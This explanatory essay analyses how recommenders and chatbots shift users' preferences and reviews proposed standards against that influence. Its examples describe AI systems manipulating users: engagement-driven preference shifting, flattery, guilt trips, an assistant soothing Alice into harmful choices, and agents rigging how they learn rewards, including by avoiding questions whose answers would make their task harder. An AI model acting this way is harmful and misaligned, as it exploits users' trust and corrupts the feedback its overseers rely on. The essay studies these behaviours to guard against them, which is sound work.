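Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but he never pursues it on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lived as a poet he would come to dislike the life, scoring it at −10 per step. By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him at it for as long as the assistant runs. His later unhappiness doesn't affect the total because only his initial preferences count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the poet's score could be arbitrarily low without changing which policy is best.

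In a second example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and then he drinks two. This satisfies his original wish perfectly, but he is now worried about his health and disappointed at missing his new target, and he scores the result at −5.

The standard is much easier to defend when the assistant helps Derek start writing than in the years that follow, when it keeps pushing a man who hates the work. One could argue that he knew what he was choosing, since he wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, and that helping him start respects his choice. But he might well have asked at the outset for the freedom to give up, and a full record of his initial preferences would include that wish. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can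 express preferences about being influenced only indirectly. Even if it could express them fully, Alice's case would remain unresolved, because she asked her assistant to ignore any later change of mind.

### Letting preferences change without the system

People outgrow their preferences whether or not they use a recommender. Counterfactual preferences allow for this, because the judge at each step is the person the user would probably have become by then under the inaction policy:

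maximise the expected value of Σ over steps t of Σ over θ of P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ)

For example, suppose a teenager loves skateboarding. Without the system, there is a 70% chance that she would still love it next year and a 30% chance that she would have moved on to chess. If she would score a video at 10 as a skateboarder and 0 as a chess player, the video counts for 7 next year, whatever the system has actually led her to like by then.

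To use this standard, a developer has to estimate what people would have wanted in a situation that never occurred. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating this from records that companies already keep. These records contain the set of items a recommender offered a user at each step, called a slate, and the item the user chose.

1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and guesses the user's current preferences.
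2. A fixed formula turns those preferences into a probability of choosing each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that users actually made. In this way it learns how preferences tend to change after particular slates, though nobody ever shows it a preference.
3. To test a new recommender before release, the researchers let it pick a slate for a simulated user. They draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add it to the history and repeat. Many such runs give an estimate of how users' preferences would develop.

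Existing users pose a further difficulty because earlier recommenders have influenced them. A second network infers from their later choices the preferences they probably had at the start. A third network estimates how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the first day.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare how people's preferences change under a recommender with how they would change if people could see everything on offer, take it all in and choose freely. Because nobody can do that, the researchers used random slates of recommendations, which at least remove any choice by the recommender. They call the resulting change in preferences a natural preference shift.

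Their measure then compares two scores for the items a user chose under the new recommender. One uses the preferences the user had at the time, and the other uses the preferences the user would have had with random slates:

gap = Σ (value of the chosen item by actual preferences − value of the same item by natural preferences)

A large gap means that the recommender is serving people things they want only because it changed their preferences. Replacing natural preferences with initial ones gives a second gap. A change in preferences does not by itself create a gap. If a recommender gave a listener a taste for jazz but kept playing her pop songs she would have liked anyway, the gap could be zero.

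### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check its estimates against the users' true preferences. They represented each taste and each item as a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Most users' tastes began near 130°.

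The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy. They expect whatever is most common in the current slate to be even more common in future ones, so a recommender can shift their preferences towards one kind of item by showing them a lot of it.

The researchers also built in two attractor points, at 80° and 270°, where users choose more consistently. If a slate has equal numbers of perfectly matching and directly opposite items, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick a matching item as an opposite one, and a user at 270° about 3,000 times as likely. A recommender can therefore earn the most engagement from users at 270°. With random slates, users drift mainly towards 80°. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user the recommender has moved there, but it would have been worth −0.77 to the same user at the start and −0.98 if the user had drifted to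 80° instead.

The researchers trained four recommenders. Two maximised engagement alone, one with a horizon of a single step and the other with a horizon of many steps. The other two had the same horizons, but the researchers subtracted both gaps from their reward. The table gives total scores for the items users chose.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
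|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty achieved the highest engagement by shifting users' preferences towards 270°. Over the whole run, the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they held before the recommender, and even lower value when judged by the preferences they would have developed without it. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but not as far.

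The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would willingly accept. A company that now uses a myopic recommender would lose less engagement, about 8%, by switching to the penalised long-horizon one. The penalised myopic recommender had higher engagement than the unpenalised one, so protecting users' earlier preferences does not always reduce engagement.

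The penalised long-horizon recommender has another odd feature. The items its users chose suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than the ones they held at the time (5.28). The formula explains how this can happen. With the weights the researchers used, subtracting the two gaps amounts to maximising the plain average of the three columns:

current − ⅓(current − initial) − ⅓(current − natural) = ⅓(current + initial + natural)

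Two thirds of the weight therefore goes to preferences that users may no longer hold or never developed. The gap can also be negative, as it is here for initial preferences. The recommender then earns a bonus for serving users' past preferences better than their current ones, and real users might find its feed slightly out of date.

The high scores in the last two columns are weak evidence that users were better off. The system was trained to raise those scores, so they mainly show that the training worked. Plots of the users' preferences provide a more independent check, because the penalty applied to the items users chose, not to their preferences. These preferences did stay closer to the initial and natural ones. But the researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from changing users. Their choice of attractor points also determined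 where "natural" drift would lead.

In these runs, the recommenders trained on the true simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores from the true rules for how preferences changed. A company would have only the learned model. Carroll and colleagues also trained the penalised long-horizon recommender on users simulated by that model, then tested it on the true simulated users. It did nearly as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

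The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one overall, but its error was largest for the system that changed users most. The data may also have been unusually helpful, since half of the histories came from a recommender that offered random slates 80% of the time, and few companies would have much data like that.

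### Is a random feed a fair comparison?

A random feed differs from no feed because it can drive people away. Someone who opens an app and finds a video about tax law and a cartoon in a language she doesn't speak will probably close it. The simulated users couldn't do this, because they had to choose something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to choose nothing, but then the comparison depends on what people do after they leave, which might be reading a novel or opening a rival app.

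Even when a system doesn't influence a man, his friends, employer, newspaper and favourite advertisers go on shaping what he wants, and some of them are less scrupulous than a recommender. If Bob's brother would have converted him to conspiracy theories anyway, then Bob's "natural" preferences are those of a convert, and the standard favours showing him the theories. The word "natural" makes this sound better than it is, since it means only that this system didn't cause the change.

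Natural change can also be worse than change with help. Under this standard, the AI trainer leaves Diana on the sofa, because without it she would have stayed tired and kept resenting nudges. A tutor would get no credit for awakening an interest in physics that a pupil wouldn't otherwise have developed. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues list this as a main weakness of the approach, since it means giving up on systems that help people develop better than they would have on their own.

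The standard doesn't even prevent bad influence. Without intervention, Derek would still want to be a poet, so his natural preferences match his initial ones and the assistant pushes him into poetry just as before. The standard fails similarly with clickbait. Suppose that without the recommender's influence the user would have seen ordinary news and stayed trusting. The recommender then earns a high score for every piece of clickbait because it is judged by the preferences of a trusting user, even though the actual user is now disillusioned and would prefer the news.

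These preferences are also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe them directly. Someone who clicks on every video about a celebrity's divorce may enjoy them, or she may click out of habit and wish she didn't. The method in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and different preferences can fit the same choices equally well. In their tests, the estimates held up under a moderately wrong assumption but were less accurate under a worse one. A wrong assumption also made the model's predictions of choices less accurate, so a company could notice some errors. The researchers acknowledge that "preferences" in their model means whatever drives the next choice, which may differ greatly from what a person wants in the long run.

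Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as a region where nothing too terrible is likely to happen, without claiming that the shifts are good. They expect the measure to raise false alarms about harmless systems. They also point out that a company can't avoid the issue by leaving preference change out of its objective, because an ordinary engagement target gives such changes a value of zero, even if a system completely overwrites what a user wanted. They argue that combining several imperfect measures is a way to hedge against the faults of each. On the lack of a clear inaction policy, they reply in their 2024 paper that developers who struggle to say what a system's absence would look like should be all the more cautious about its influence.

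These replies make a good case for using the measure as a warning before release. If a new recommender would change users in ways they were very unlikely to change on their own, someone should find out why. The change may be good; the recommender may be teaching them physics, for example. The case for training on the measure is weaker, because nobody investigates the changes during training, so the system learns to avoid the good ones along with the bad.

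### Putting the verdict out of reach

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, used counterfactuals to solve a more general problem. They studied agents that learn what people want from them while already acting on what they have learned so far, and they illustrated the danger with an envelope. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise one of the following:

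- The reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect this.
- The reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write down an easy one itself.
- The reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note won't tell it anything about what would otherwise have been there.

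Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect, on average, to learn. In their main example, a parent's answer determines whether a child becomes a banker or a doctor, and banking brings rewards more easily. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child decides the answer by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

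A process can pass the test for rigging and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse which side it will want to win. Either way, it has the same chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process isn't riggable. But an agent that reverses its goal can achieve it by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

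The researchers' remedy applies to any such learning process. They pick a default policy, work out what the process would have concluded if the agent had followed it, and make that conclusion the agent's goal, whatever the agent actually does. To test this, they put the parents on a small grid with some money, worth 10 to a future banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a future doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

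| What the agent knows | Agent that learns by asking | Agent with the counterfactual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Goes to the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money: expects 4.9, really gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Nothing: all four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, really gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

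In the middle row, the agent can in effect predict what both parents would say, but as long as it doesn't ask, it can treat the two careers as equally likely to be right and choose based on money. A chatbot might likewise do better by never asking a user a question whose answer would make its task harder.

The counterfactual goal stops the agent from influencing the verdict but lets whoever chooses the default policy influence it. If the researchers had made the default a visit to the father, the agent in the first row would have had to become a doctor. Carroll and colleagues' random feed has the same role as this default.

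Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers who want an uninfluenceable one therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" a "parent". That is a serious drawback for chatbots, which companies constantly correct as they find new faults. The method wouldn't help Derek either, because his assistant already couldn't influence his initial preferences, and it made him unhappy by satisfying them.

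### Finding the comparison among real users

Researchers can estimate what a group of people would have wanted without a system by observing a similar group that doesn't use it. In recent trials, Shi and colleagues asked people for their preference before the conversation, and Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot in their three-week trial. Designs like these provide initial preferences and a counterfactual without requiring a neural network or a random feed.

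Those trials compared what people wanted or felt afterwards. To come closer to Carroll and colleagues' measure, a company could keep a random group of new users off its recommender for several months, then show them items the recommender had picked for people who started with similar tastes. It could ask the group how much they would like to see more items like these. If the recommender's own users liked the items and the comparison group disliked them, that would suggest the recommender had changed its users' tastes.

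This would be slow and imperfect. People in the comparison group would use other apps in the meantime, and they would see posts by friends whom the recommender had influenced. They might also dislike a good item only because they had missed earlier ones they needed to understand it. The company could tell that its recommender had changed what users wanted on average, but not what any one of them would have wanted without it.

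### Decisions that people would not otherwise have taken

European law contains a similar counterfactual test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans certain systems that cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The counterfactual is only one of several conditions. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, sets them out:

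- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision they would not have made otherwise.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

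The European Commission's guidelines count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. They are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case separately, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

These conditions avoid some of the problems with natural preferences. A tutor who wins a pupil over to physics leads the pupil to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, but doesn't break the law, because the tutor neither deceives nor harms the pupil. The test also concerns decisions, which leave more evidence than preferences do. A company that never meant to distort anyone's behaviour can still meet the distortion condition, because the effect is enough. It is harder to say whether a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative when a training process found it and nobody chose it.

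Someone would still have to prove what people would otherwise have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 people who use a chatbot take out a risky loan, compared with 30 of 100 similar people who don't use it. If the difference isn't due to chance, at least 10 of the 40 borrowed because of the chatbot. The number could be as high as 40, if the chatbot also deterred all 30 users who would have borrowed without it. These figures are good evidence of the chatbot's effect on the group, and the law's wording covers groups. But a borrower who sued could not use them alone to show that the chatbot had persuaded her.

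Alice's assistant might meet several of the conditions. She orders food she would not otherwise have ordered, and it harms her health. If the assistant had told her the food was safe, the case against it would be fairly straightforward. But if it had only soothed her worries, a lawyer for the company could argue that her decision was as informed as before.

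## What other tests of acceptable influence have been proposed?

The EU's ban covers only influence that causes significant harm, so it does not apply to most of what recommenders and chatbots do to people. Researchers have proposed broader tests. Some change what training rewards, while others are based on how a person changed, or on whether they would endorse the change on reflection.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

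Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to stop a system from gaining by changing users' preferences, even when its designer can't say which preferences users ought to have. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

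In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a recommendation can lead to clicks by two routes:

- recommendation → click
- recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks

Ordinary training over many steps rewards clicks gained by either route. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the recommendation to the preferences:

credit for an action = reward from that action, calculated with the preferences the user would have had after a default action

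The recommender still affects the real user's preferences, but it no longer gets any credit for clicks that it gains by doing so.

The designer has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, assuming a simple rule for how preferences drift, or holding preferences fixed. Simulating a trustworthy policy is similar to using the counterfactual preferences described in the previous section, except that the system restarts from the user's current state at every decision.

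They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because most of the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it now plans from a situation in which that path is clear.

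This flexibility has a drawback in Bob's case. A recommender with a path-specific objective would not convert him to conspiracy theories. But if a friend converted him, the recommender would use his new preferences, by which he scores the next theory at +100, and would keep showing him more. Like a myopic recommender, it would keep him converted without having any incentive to.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated visitors' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. All three defaults slowed the drift in visitors' interests, with little loss of accuracy. But the method protects only what its designers treat as delicate, so a company that counted people's attachment to a warm chatbot as loyalty would leave the incentive to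 create that attachment in place.

Users' interests still drifted in the simulation, because they always came to like what they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled clumsily.

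They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe how this stability could fail. The content that most interests someone with a particular outlook may also radicalise them. A recommender would then get full credit for showing something interesting, with radicalisation as a side effect.

The method also relies on simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments on real users can't measure the quantity it needs without further assumptions, because the same user would have to see a recommendation and still develop as if they hadn't seen it.

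### Ruling out influence altogether

A stricter rule would forbid side effects too. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that maximises real-time reward using only policies under which the user's cognitive state develops with exactly the same probabilities as it would if the system did nothing. This rule protects Bob and also stops Derek's assistant from pushing him into life as a poet, which he would hate.

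A rule against influencing the user's cognitive state would rule out nearly everything an assistant could do. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only policy the rule allows or prefers. Their model counts beliefs and moods as part of a cognitive state, so the rule, read literally, would ban an assistant from telling someone that it is going to rain. The assistant could still delete spam that its user would never have noticed.

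The rule can also prevent a system from protecting people. If Bob's brother is about to convert him, the assistant is not allowed to show Bob a rebuttal, because Bob would then develop differently than he would have without it.

A designer could forbid changes in values but allow changes in beliefs. That rule would permit a weather forecast, but it would also forbid much teaching, which often changes what people care about as well as what they know. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues discuss software that chooses the order of maths exercises to improve learning, which would be useless if it could not influence pupils. People may also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them to study more maths, and a ban on such influence would override their request in the name of protecting their autonomy.

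### Getting every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal permits influence if nobody the user could become would object to it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it meets this condition:

total score of the policy ≥ total score of inaction, according to every cognitive state the person could reach

If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making it worse for another.

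In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. Over three steps, his original self scores inaction at +30. Showing him one conspiracy theory and then stopping would score −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and showing him more would score even lower. The test also rules out nudging Diana to exercise, because her tired self objects.

A language app could do better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lena is mildly interested in Spanish and would come to love it.

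| Who scores three steps | A lesson every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Lena as she is now | +15 | 0 |
| Lena once she loves Spanish | +60 | 0 |
| Lena if bad teaching had put her off | −30 | 0 |

If Lena could reach only the states in the top two rows, the lessons would pass, even though they change her. But if the app could also teach so badly that she came to hate Spanish, the Lena in the bottom row would get a vote too, and she would reject the lessons. Her vote counts even if the app would never teach that way, because the rule includes every state that some policy could bring about. The more ways a system could change people, the more of their possible selves can veto what it does. The rule would therefore hardly allow a chatbot to help its users if it could turn them against anything.

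A test that counts only the selves a policy actually produces would allow Lena's lessons, but the policy would then affect who judges it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system that kept him that way would never be judged by original Bob.

The test also favors inaction, which always passes. That seems reasonable for a new recommender, which people can live without. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot talking to someone in a mental health crisis, where saying nothing could be disastrous and just one of the person's possible selves, if it resented interference, could veto any help.

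The proposal does have an advantage over every other objective in the comparison, because it can't make the system's existence harmful as judged by any of the user's possible selves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether to build the system if no useful action passes the test. I think the rule works better for identifying easy cases than for limiting everything a system does.

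### Choosing one self as the authority

A developer can settle disagreements between a user's selves by letting one of them score every step, such as the user when sober or an idealised user who is well informed and free of cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues count Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as an example of this approach. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

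This test is attractive when Bob's two selves differ only in how much they know. If the conspiracy theories are false, a well-informed Bob would presumably reject them, so nobody needs to weigh one self against the other.

But people can also change what they value without learning anything that favors the new values over the old. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from cases in which people discover what they wanted all along. After such a change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. A barrister who gives up her career to raise her children may understand both lives well and care about different things than she did before. More information would not settle whether to judge the change by her old preferences or her new ones.

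Removing biases involves moral judgements too. Diana's wish to stay on the sofa could reflect a failure of willpower or a reasonable view of how to spend an evening after work. Whoever designs idealised Diana has to decide which, and that decision largely determines whether the system will nudge her. A company that made the same choice for all its users would be applying one view of a good life to millions of people.

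Judging by an idealised Bob also raises practical problems. If he knew everything, he would have no use for an encyclopaedia, but the real Bob might need one badly, so the developer has to ask what idealised Bob would want for the real one. Nobody can check the answer, because idealised Bob doesn't exist. Even a well-chosen judge could favour a policy that makes the real person miserable, just as Derek's wish to be a poet makes him miserable.

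### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann proposes judging the process by which people's values change instead of the result. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy works much as in politics, where a fair election can produce a bad government. The duty not to prevent legitimate change also rules out locking people's values in place, which a simple ban on influence might not.

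Ammann compares people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The outcome is the same, but Daniel directed the process and could have stopped, slowed down or tried something else, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do any of these things. This difference is a reason to object to what happened to Elsa, whether or not jazz is worth loving.

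Finley, who comes to like jazz through a recommender's videos, falls between Daniel and Elsa. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and habit-forming videos may have made it harder to stop watching. Ammann leaves this case open. Most users of recommenders are more like Finley than like either of the other two, so the test is least decisive in the cases developers would most often apply it to.

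The ability to change course is an imperfect test of acceptable influence. Some acceptable arrangements fail it, as when someone reasonably enters a treatment programme that she can't leave for a month, because she knows she would quit on the third day. The test can also pass harmful influence, since being free to stop protects people only if they can still see why they might want to. Alice could have told her assistant to stop soothing her at any moment, but its soothing removed her reason for doing so.

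Developers also need to know what caused a change in a user's preferences before they can judge it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences vary over time, finds signs of several causes. Some people seem to be working out a considered view, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Others may be answering inconsistently, in which case training should smooth out the variation.

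### Signs of manipulation

In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive and intent concern the system, while covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they willingly accept it and coercion if they don't.

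It is hard to say how much people need to know. Most viewers realise that a recommender is built to keep them watching, but few know what it predicts about them, and its designers may not understand every strategy it has learned. Asking people whether a system changed them is also unreliable, since some will say yes just because they were asked.

Open influence can be manipulative too. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of a guilt trip in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). A companion chatbot might respond to "goodnight" by describing how lonely it will be. This response hides very little, but the user may still stay.

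Most people care about harm, but Carroll and colleagues point out that deciding which changes are harmful is politically fraught. Under a definition they cite, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This again depends on a counterfactual, and it leaves "better off" undefined. But if the test left out harm, the maths software would count as manipulative along with Alice's assistant.

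A legal test based on intent is hard to apply when a system learns a manipulative technique in training that nobody chose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the system's intention could be derived from its designer's, or that courts could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. Foreseeability would be easier to establish. For example, a company that had withdrawn one chatbot for flattering people would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen flattery in the next one.

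Together, the four signs make a decent case against Alice's assistant. Its training rewarded soothing, her health suffered, and she probably didn't know that training had favoured this behaviour because it satisfied users. It is unknown whether the assistant planned its influence. None of these signs depends on Alice being unhappy with the result.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they want or how they live. For example, Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender consider the answer. Meta could later ask whether they approved of any change.

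This test uses what people say they want, and many would probably ask to see less than they now click on. But a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to ignore those requests. Some meta-preferences are also objectionable, such as a wish to become more hostile towards a minority. Meta-preferences can also change, as Alice's did between her request to refuse all future orders of fast food and her later request to forget it.

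### Would people endorse it on reflection?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, sets this test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user may be happy to receive working code without learning how to write it, but Claude should treat someone who wants to improve their programming differently. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a caring friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

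OpenAI describes its intended model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This allows for useful long conversations, but someone at OpenAI has to decide which time is beneficial. The company is wary of such judgements elsewhere. It says that it would be ruling on morality far too broadly if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

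Both standards are better than counting clicks. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less might not have endorsed their reliance on it. But these documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models may not always do so. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, including tests for sycophancy.

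This test is difficult because a system can shape people's reflection as well as their preferences. Alice may think carefully about her new attitude to food and endorse it using values her assistant has shaped. Some people will even reflect with the chatbot's help. If a user asks Claude whether she relies on it too much, its answer becomes part of the reflection she is supposed to use to judge it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described a flattering chatbot as fair or honest, so they might well trust such an answer. The word "would" also means that Claude often has to predict what a person would endorse without asking them.

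It is enough to require that people's reflection be free of influence from the system they are judging, since requiring freedom from all influence would disqualify everyone. Courts similarly accept jurors whose pasts have shaped their views, as long as the defendant hasn't influenced them. A company could ask people to judge their use of a chatbot after they have spent a few weeks without it and heard the case against it from someone with no stake in the answer. This would remove much of the misinformation and habit, but it wouldn't undo a lasting change in values, so Alice might still pass.

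Askell and colleagues supplement the endorsement test by telling Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery, isolation and support for unhealthy patterns are corrosive. This guidance would count against Alice's assistant even if she endorsed everything it did. But they consider paternalism and moralising disrespectful too, and a chatbot that kept lecturing a contented Alice about her diet would be doing both. They also want people to feel better off after talking to Claude, a form of approval that a flatterer can win.

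### Checks that companies could run now

Companies can look for harmful influence without agreeing on which of a user's selves should judge it. The simplest step is to ask users how much they expect to use the product next month, then compare their answers with their actual use. A person who planned on ten hours and spent thirty may have made an unrealistic resolution. But if the company randomly assigned people to two recommenders, unrealistic resolutions should be equally common in both groups. If one group exceeded its plans by more than the other, that would suggest the recommender caused the difference.

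Delayed ratings can correct first impressions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots had lost most of their early lead in ratings after a month, so a company that waited would have better predicted how much people would go on enjoying them. But the same people's interest in AI companionship had risen, and the company would have missed this if it had asked only for ratings of the chatbots.

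Delaying the survey works best when users have had time to learn of their mistakes from the consequences, as did those who regretted sending messages that Claude wrote. A survey a month later might reveal that the chatbot had praised a bad business plan, but it would probably miss a false belief that nothing had tested.

Surveys may also undercount regret, because the people with the most to regret may have stopped using the product. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice and 20 come to regret it. If half of the 80 satisfied users answer a survey but only 2 of the 20 unhappy ones do, the company will find 2 regrets in 42 answers, a rate of about 5% when the true rate is 20%. It could reduce this error by choosing people at random before they take the advice and paying them to answer later, even if they have left.

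There is little direct evidence on how well such surveys detect changed values. Like ratings, they can miss a change when the person is glad of it and so has no regret to report.

Another test is to measure outcomes outside the product, which don't depend on anyone's approval. Alice might give favorable answers to every survey while her blood pressure rose. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues measured such outcomes, including emotional health and satisfaction with one's social life. Neither found that warmer or more flattering chatbots left people better off.

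Such effects are usually small, so detecting them requires large trials. A company would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. That is expensive for a university but easy for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company would still have to decide which outcomes matter, for example whether a small fall in polarisation, like the one in Stray and colleagues' trial, is worth a slightly worse experience for users.

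These checks are useful only while chatbots aren't trained to pass them. If a chatbot were trained on ratings collected after a month, training would reward it for becoming a habit by then. Meta's experience with its character chatbots suggests keeping some measures out of training. A second reward model, built from different conversations, indicated a problem with the twelfth version, which the test with real users confirmed.
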